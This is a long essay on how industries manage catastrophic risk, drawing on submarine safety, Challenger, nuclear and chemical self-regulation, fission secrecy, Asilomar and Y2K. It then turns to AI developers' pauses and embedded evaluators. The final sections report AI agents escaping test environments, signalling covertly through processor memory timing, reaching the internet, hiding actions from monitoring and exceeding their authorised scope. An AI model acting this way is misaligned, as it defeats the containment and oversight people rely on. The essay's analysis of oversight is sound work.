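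According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. It has still never lost a certified boat. But this comparison overstates the improvement, because only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. At the post-war rate, we would expect six or seven losses in the next 40 years, and chance alone would produce one or fewer only about 1% of the time. One of the three post-war boats sank after battery explosions and another after a collision, so only the *Thresher* clearly had the kind of failure that SUBSAFE addresses. The best evidence for the programme is that it fixes specific faults that investigators found in the *Thresher*.

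Signed records can also be false. From 1985 to 2017, the chief metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. No audit caught the fraud, which came out when a colleague due to replace her noticed suspicious figures. Independently repeating a fifth of the tests, as in the Gujarat trial, would almost certainly have exposed her within a few years.

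In the mid-1980s the Navy reviewed SUBSAFE after audits turned up discrepancies and several components failed. Sullivan reports that the reviewers found an unacceptable level of complacency "fostered by past success", and that people had begun to see standards as goals rather than requirements. NASA lost a space shuttle for similar reasons in the same period.

### How NASA got used to a warning

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first seen gas erode an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the shuttle came back safely, so NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. They did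 the same when later flights came back with worse damage.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. If she is right, firing reckless managers would not have solved the problem, since careful people can take the same small steps.

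On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion.

The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. They mostly discussed flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. Looking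 only at failures hid this pattern, which is the reverse of the problem of looking only at successes.

Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that it was unsafe, which they couldn't do because the shuttle had flown so few times in cold weather. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, instead requires proof that a submarine is safe, just as drug approval requires proof that a drug is safe.

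An organisation can also track the wrong safety measures. BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, argues that BP had concentrated on the safety of individual workers and neglected the hazards that cause explosions. A blast at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 in 2010. In a survey a few weeks before the blowout, 46% of the rig's crew felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

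### Are some accidents unavoidable?

NASA could have prevented the *Challenger* accident by listening to people who already understood the danger. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have disasters even if everyone listens to warnings. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, where several minor faults combined and misled the operators.

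Perrow thought that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. In a complex system, small failures interact in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step triggers the next before anyone can intervene. Complexity requires giving operators freedom to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could provide both. Adding safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

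Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow. They studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which ran dangerous operations every day with few serious accidents. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but in a busy moment the decision can pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly and take small errors seriously. The researchers concluded that these crews combined central control with local freedom, which Perrow had thought impossible.

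Both sides have trouble with evidence. The Berkeley group chose organisations because they had good records, which is selection on success. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so his supporters can put any number of safe years down to luck. Even a very long record settles little. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, a standard rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*:

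3/4,000 per reactor-year × 94 reactors = about 0.07 meltdowns a year

So the record is still compatible with a meltdown every 14 years or so.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the history of American nuclear weapons for close calls. He found many that the absence of an accidental explosion had hidden, and he sided largely with Perrow. The Berkeley group could answer that the safeguards worked each time. A better test would compare many plants that differ both in design and in the quality of their training and reporting. If complex, tightly coupled plants have more serious accidents even among the best-run plants, then culture can't make up for design. If they don't, the Berkeley group is right. Frederick Wolf's study of American refineries (2001) found more hazardous releases at the more complex ones, which favours Perrow, though it doesn't show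 how safe the best-run complex refineries could be.

The two theories conflict less in practice than they seem to. Perrow accepted that most accidents, including *Challenger*, come from ordinary failures and pressure to stay on schedule. Better habits can therefore prevent many accidents, even if he is right that some are unavoidable.

### Reactor operators who inspect one another

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government rules. Companies that ran reactors also had a selfish reason, since another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

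*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked around 2010. About 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

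INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 reactor-owning companies in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer also saw the grades and charged highly rated plants less. A company that left INPO had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight or risk losing its insurance.

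The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job, and they kept pressing when the owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel that INPO convened condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs. INPO probably could not have achieved this if the government had been unable to close the plant.

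INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that a typical nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most plants had none by 2007. Workers' collective radiation dose fell to a seventh of its earlier level, and plants' output rose from 63% to over 91% of their maximum.

INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new requirements for training, equipment and control rooms, and many reactors in the early 1980s were new and still had faults to fix. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger, more experienced companies bought up reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked those later changes to a 10% increase in reactors' output, mostly from shorter or less frequent outages. Unplanned shutdowns cost owners a lot of money, so they had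 good reason to avoid them even without INPO. Fewer shutdowns also don't guarantee a lower risk of a meltdown. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years without INPO or the NRC stopping it.

INPO probably deserves substantial credit for making American reactors safer, since it spread good practice between companies and got rid of some bad managers. But no comparable group of American reactors operated outside it, so nobody can measure how much of the improvement it caused.

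### The chemical industry's gentler version

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member of their main trade association had to adopt. It included over 100 management practices for areas such as pollution and emergency planning, but it set no targets for results, and companies assessed their own progress.

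Not every chemical company belonged to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could compare members with non-members. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They then tested whether members' scores improved faster than non-members'.

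Members of the programme did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the programme made members worse. Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to belong. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme could have looked successful even though membership had little to do with the improvement.

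King and Lenox explain the result by the lack of penalties. A company with a poor record could join, look as responsible as the other members and do little. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law made harsh penalties difficult because it restricts how far rivals can punish one another. There are other possible explanations, such as members reporting their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier.

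Responsible Care did protect the companies themselves. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after the industry's crisis, and less after the programme began. A code can do this by reassuring outsiders, whether or not it makes plants safer.

The record on accidents is better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Its main method estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. This estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators led firms to join but did not affect accidents in any other way. That may be wrong, since pressure from one regulator might make a firm more careful in general. A simpler comparison of similar plants gave a much smaller reduction,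 of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

In 2005 the association began requiring its members to be certified by outsiders. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found that the requirement had no significant effect on accidents, but they cite evidence that members then cut pollution more than non-members did. They suggest that plants already had reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys the company's property and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Voluntary codes therefore seem most likely to work against dangers that firms already want to avoid, and outside checks seem to matter more for other dangers.

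### Peer pressure among AI developers

The nearest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members must develop frontier models, show a commitment to safety and contribute to the Forum's work. In 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which is useful in the same way as INPO's exchange of lessons between plants. But the Forum's published terms give it no power to inspect, grade or fine a member. Its strongest penalty is presumably expulsion, and an expelled company would still be free to build and sell its models.

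| | INPO | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Every American reactor operator | Companies that choose to join the Forum |
| Inspection | Peers visit each plant every two years | No regular peer inspection |
| Grades | Based on inside access, shown privately to rivals | From outside groups, mostly using public information |
| Insurance | Bad grades raise premiums | No shared insurer that sees grades |
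| Regulator | Can close a plant | No federal licence to withdraw in the United States |

In one promising experiment with peer inspection, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. The tests used expertise that few outsiders have, but they covered only the models. Inspection teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also examine how managers make decisions and whether staff feel able to object.

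Outside groups have tried to grade whole companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management in July 2025, and the best score was 35%. The two groups used different methods and reached similar conclusions, so the low marks are worth taking seriously. However, Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. A company can also raise its score by publishing more documents without changing how it works.

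Employees can see much more than outsiders, so it is important to protect whistleblowers. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI developer can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. Since January 2026, it has protected employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices such a danger may not qualify. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act took effect in August 2026.

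Legal protection may not be enough when a large part of an employee's wealth is in company shares. In 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the story came out. A whistleblower law would not have stopped the launch that Thiokol's engineers opposed, because they spoke up in time and to the right people, and their managers overruled them. An AI developer that wanted to copy SUBSAFE would need a technical office that could block a release on its own, and whose staff did not answer to the people responsible for the release date. It would also need rules that managers couldn't rewrite when the rules became inconvenient, as some developers have done with their pledges to pause.

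AI companies could adopt some of INPO's methods without waiting for a government. They could lend one another inspectors and show the grades to every chief executive. Sharing would be harder for them than for INPO's founding companies, most of which were local monopolies and lost little by helping one another. But INPO kept its members sharing after many of them began to compete. The lack of a regulator is a bigger obstacle. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes use the threat of regulation, or pressure from campaigning groups, to discipline their members. INPO could keep its grades secret partly because the NRC carried out its own inspections. If AI developers graded one another in secret without such an agency, outsiders could not tell whether their programme was more like INPO or Responsible Care.

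## Acting before harm occurs

Most of the arrangements described so far followed a disaster. The Navy set up SUBSAFE after the *Thresher* sank, and reactor owners founded INPO after Three Mile Island. Waiting for a disaster is too dangerous if the first one could be irreversible. So it matters how often people have reduced a risk before it hurt anyone, and what made that possible.

### Two surveys of early action

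In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for people who had tackled a severe and complicated problem decades ahead, before scientists were broadly concerned about it and without experience of similar problems or feedback. *Feedback* here means information about whether a safety measure works, received in time to correct it. People preparing for advanced AI may have to manage without much feedback, and Korzekwa wanted to know whether anyone had done so before.

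He spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases and marked them out of 10 on seven criteria, giving high marks for acting early and with little help. He could not find enough information to rate one case. He then took a weighted average of the marks, with earliness counting for 45% and lack of feedback for 23%. For comparison, he also rated two cases that earlier research had covered in depth: the physicist Leo Szilárd's efforts against nuclear danger, and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

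| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Szilárd and nuclear weapons | 7.24 |
| Early warning of antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 |
| *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 |
| Year 2000 computer problem | 5.76 |
| Asilomar conference | 5.70 |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 3.90 |

None of the new cases scored higher than Szilárd's, but the score measures foresight, not success. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book whose forecasts of mass famine proved wrong, scored higher than the repair of the world's computers before 2000. The scores are also very rough. Korzekwa gave each case a high and a low estimate, and more than half of the high estimates were above Szilárd's score. A few more hours of reading could easily have changed which case ranked first.

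The finding about feedback depends less on exact scores. On a scale where 10 meant almost no feedback, the cases averaged 3.8 and none scored above 7. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who planned to retreat into Alpine fortresses if anyone invaded, could study other countries' wars. Korzekwa suggested that feedback may be so common that it will be available for AI too, or that AI may be a rare exception. A search for examples may also miss early efforts without feedback, if most of them fail and leave little trace.

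Good examples are scarce. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a list of efforts that began about 15 years or more ahead of a risk, has only four entries. Three are actions Szilárd took on nuclear weapons, and the fourth is a novel by H. G. Wells.

Loke (2021), in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for scientists or companies that had worked together to protect outsiders, with little involvement from government. Loke spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads and rated how private the effort was, whether it addressed harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Six cases resembled AI development and had enough records to examine further. Five circumstances seemed to make such efforts more likely:

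- People can see the danger, usually because of a recent event.
- The government looks ready to step in if nobody else does.
- The field is small.
- Gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, support the effort.
- Some eminent scientists support it too.

Loke warned that the ratings were subjective and that most of the six cases came from biotechnology. The list is also biased towards success, because it includes only cases where somebody organised. By contrast, attempts at self-governance failed in nanotechnology, where no event had made the danger vivid.

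Neither survey can show what share of risks people deal with in time, because that would require a list of every danger they could have foreseen, including the ones they ignored. It is also hard to prove that prevention worked, because the harm might not have occurred anyway.

### Keeping fission secret

Szilárd fled Germany in 1933 and soon began to think about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron would strike an atom and release more neutrons to strike other atoms. He patented the idea in 1934 and later persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian takes the view that the patent achieved little. Nobody yet knew of a nuclear reaction that would work, and Szilárd planned to start his search with iridium, 15 places before uranium in the periodic table.

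At the end of 1938, physicists discovered that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used the physicists' letters and interviews to reconstruct what they did next.

Szilárd, by then in New York, first asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men considered themselves cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while to Szilárd it meant preparing for one. On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the main rival, that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on a policy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

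The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. German troops had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. On 31 March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

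Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear energy. He also wrongly believed that the Americans had already released the key result. Weart thinks the French, who knew the plan only as the project of two refugees, might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it.

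On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began to support research.

A second attempt to withhold fission research worked in 1940. Szilárd held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but kept it secret after a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. A committee of physicists reviewed them by post, and Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account from 1945, calls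 the arrangement voluntary and very successful.

The war explains much of the change. Ernest Lawrence, of Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. But the plan was also better. A single refusal in Paris had wrecked the 1939 pact between laboratories. Under the 1940 plan, an American who wanted to publish needed an editor to agree. Breit's promise about dates also meant that scientists lost less by waiting.

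The carbon measurement may have mattered most. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they tried to build reactors with heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace is more cautious in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the institute summarised in *New report* (2015). Grace concluded that Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

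Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in the *Physical Review*, an American journal, and took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. Szilárd wanted Germany's enemies to get nuclear weapons first, not to prevent them altogether, and he later helped to build the first reactor. The case that scored highest for foresight is therefore a precedent for denying a technology to a rival, which is very different from persuading everyone to hold back.

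### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists went further than Szilárd by asking one another to stop some experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria with new genes might resist antibiotics or spread cancer, and the work could be done in ordinary laboratories in the middle of cities.

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. Most scientists were willing to comply, according to Issues in Science and Technology. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the pause.

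They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated hazard. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the riskiest permitted work needed sealed rooms with filtered air. Biologists added a second barrier by using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Later federal standards required one class of these bacteria to have a survival rate below one in 100 million. A few experiments remained off limits.

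The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued rules based on this scheme in June 1976. Scientists who ignored them could lose funding. The rules did not apply to private companies, but some cities passed rules of their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held public hearings for months and then required a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so its stricter rules evidently did not drive the field away.

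From 1978 the NIH gradually relaxed its rules, as experiments suggested that the hazards were much smaller than people had feared. According to MIRI's summary, another study by Grace concluded that the specific dangers that prompted the conference were effectively nonexistent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. Grace also found that the conference seems to have improved general laboratory safety and may have averted government regulation. Loke describes avoiding regulation as one of the main motives for the conference.

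Asilomar is therefore evidence that scientists can pause research together, resume it under strict rules, and loosen the rules when they learn more, but it can't count as a disaster averted. The scientists involved had advantages that AI developers lack. Their field was small, one funder had great influence, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. The pause was also short, and everyone could expect it to end.

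### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. A computer that read 2000 as "00" might calculate that a loan from 1999 had been running for 00 − 99 = −99 years. Engineers feared that errors like this would stop payments, power stations and hospital equipment on 1 January 2000.

The Year 2000 bug was unusually easy to prepare for because people knew its date and cause in advance. Engineers could set a test machine's clock forward and see what broke, and some programs failed early because they dealt with future dates. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued over tills that crashed when customers used credit cards expiring in 2000. Each firm also stood to suffer from its own failures, so it had good reason to pay for repairs.

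Preparing for Y2K was laborious but simple in outline. An organisation listed its systems, identified the essential ones, and repaired or replaced them. It tested each system alone and together with the systems it exchanged data with, and planned how to keep operating if any failed anyway. The United States spent roughly $100 billion, and common estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. In 1998 Congress passed a law limiting how firms' statements about their readiness could be used in lawsuits, so that firms would share what they had learned.

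Very little went wrong on the day, but there were some serious failures. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

Critics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent much less on Y2K repairs and also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin made a similar point about American schools and small businesses, many of which had done little to prepare. They argued that if the repairs had prevented a catastrophe, organisations that skipped them should have had one.

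Defenders have several replies. Some of the low spenders depended less on computers, or still had staff who could do the work by hand. Many used the same commercial software as everyone else, so they benefited when suppliers fixed it. Those who started late could also learn from others which systems needed attention. A shop can repair a till after it fails, while a bank with millions of lines of old code might not recover in time.

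These replies give good reasons for repairing the banks' and governments' main systems, where programmers found real errors. They give weaker reasons for the total spending, because much of it went on checking equipment that would have kept working. A fair test would compare organisations in one country that used similar software but spent different amounts. AI Impacts described the problem as easy to address even for people who started fairly late, so it is a weak precedent for a danger with no known date or agreed repair.

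### Technologies that people held back

Nobody had to give up something valuable to repair a computer. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) used case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger to draw lessons from three technologies that people held back despite large potential benefits.

- *Geoengineering*, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
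- *Nuclear power* faces bans in some countries and costly rules in others. Korzekwa says that safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- *Human challenge trials*, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. The first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa thinks that social norms did much to reduce risks before harm occurred, especially where regulators enforced them. Regulators also tend to refuse approval, for the same reason as in drug approval. Scientists are especially influential early on. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo by writing about geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on one form of it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

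Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone had a strong incentive to go ahead. A country that cools the planet shares the benefit with everyone else, and a drug company earns only part of what an earlier vaccine is worth to the public. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. The three cases are also weak evidence that restraint is good in itself, because people can hold back a useful technology as easily as a dangerous one. Korzekwa thinks the current approach to nuclear safety, for example, is gravely mistaken.

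A current example began in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, while a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not stop it. The scientists thought creating one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped.

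The campaign against building mirror bacteria has most of the advantages on Loke's list, including a small field, eminent supporters and a few influential funders. No frightening event prompted it, so its outcome will help show whether argument alone can persuade scientists to hold back. But scientists still disagree about where to stop. Some want to build a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, because it could help produce long-lasting drugs. Others see this as a step towards a mirror cell. Success would also be weak evidence about AI because, unlike with AI, few people have a commercial reason to build a whole mirror bacterium.

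### Pledges and pauses by AI companies

AI developers have made several promises to slow down, and OpenAI took steps to do so more than once in 2026. The value of these steps depends on whether they came before any harm, bound competitors, and lasted.

| Step | Before harm? | Bound competitors? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Yes | No | About two and a half years |
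| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | After the Hugging Face attack | No, it asked for means to do so | Only a request |
| OpenAI's August pause | After the Hugging Face attack | No | Two weeks for some training |
| OpenAI's September pause | After an escape that it contained | No | 11 days |
| OpenAI's shelved release | Before public use | No | Unclear |

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leading developers are often close together, so a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead may never apply. The change is still reasonable to argue for, because a careful company that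 stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Joliot's team had reasoned in a similar way about publishing.

In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", from late July, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to deal with this problem. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means to control the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

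The letter is an impressive sign of agreement because many signatories would lose money or influence in a slowdown. However, it asked for the ability to slow down, which is a much easier request to sign than one for an actual slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the proposed tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

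OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the pause the company announced in August: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's own threshold for critical cyberattack abilities. The second reason is a true example of acting before harm occurs, since it concerned what the model might be able to do. OpenAI released Astra in September, with limits on its cyber abilities.

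On 20 September OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its test environments. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes how agents OpenAI had isolated from one another exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that some agents had reached the live internet.

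Training resumed on 1 October under a new rule that frontier models in training work with stored copies of web pages and have no internet access. This resembles Asilomar on a small scale, because OpenAI used the pause to build better containment and kept it after training resumed. But OpenAI wrote the rule, tested it and decided that it was good enough, and no competitor had to follow it.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of the improvement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By late October the company had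 told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so its summer and autumn pauses came too late to count as prevention.

OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of prevention. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had put off the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did not wait for anyone outside the company to be hurt. The decision protected the public from a faulty product, but it did less to reduce the danger of the model escaping during testing.

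### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow AI progress. He proposed that each developer first admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. A company can take this step alone, while the later steps require coordination between companies and between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match the first step.

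METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a forerunner of embedding a team in an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. An embedded team can go further by watching a model during training and asking employees what worries them.

Anthropic acted first, giving the outside evaluator METR access on terms it announced on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted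 content. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is in a lower tier and needs approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but admitted the parallel is imperfect. The important difference is that bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is still at Anthropic by invitation.

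Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a different problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The same day, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions is that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture helps clients adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so it is hard to see how it could meet that condition.

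OpenAI's version followed on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that it fell well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint might well keep quiet.

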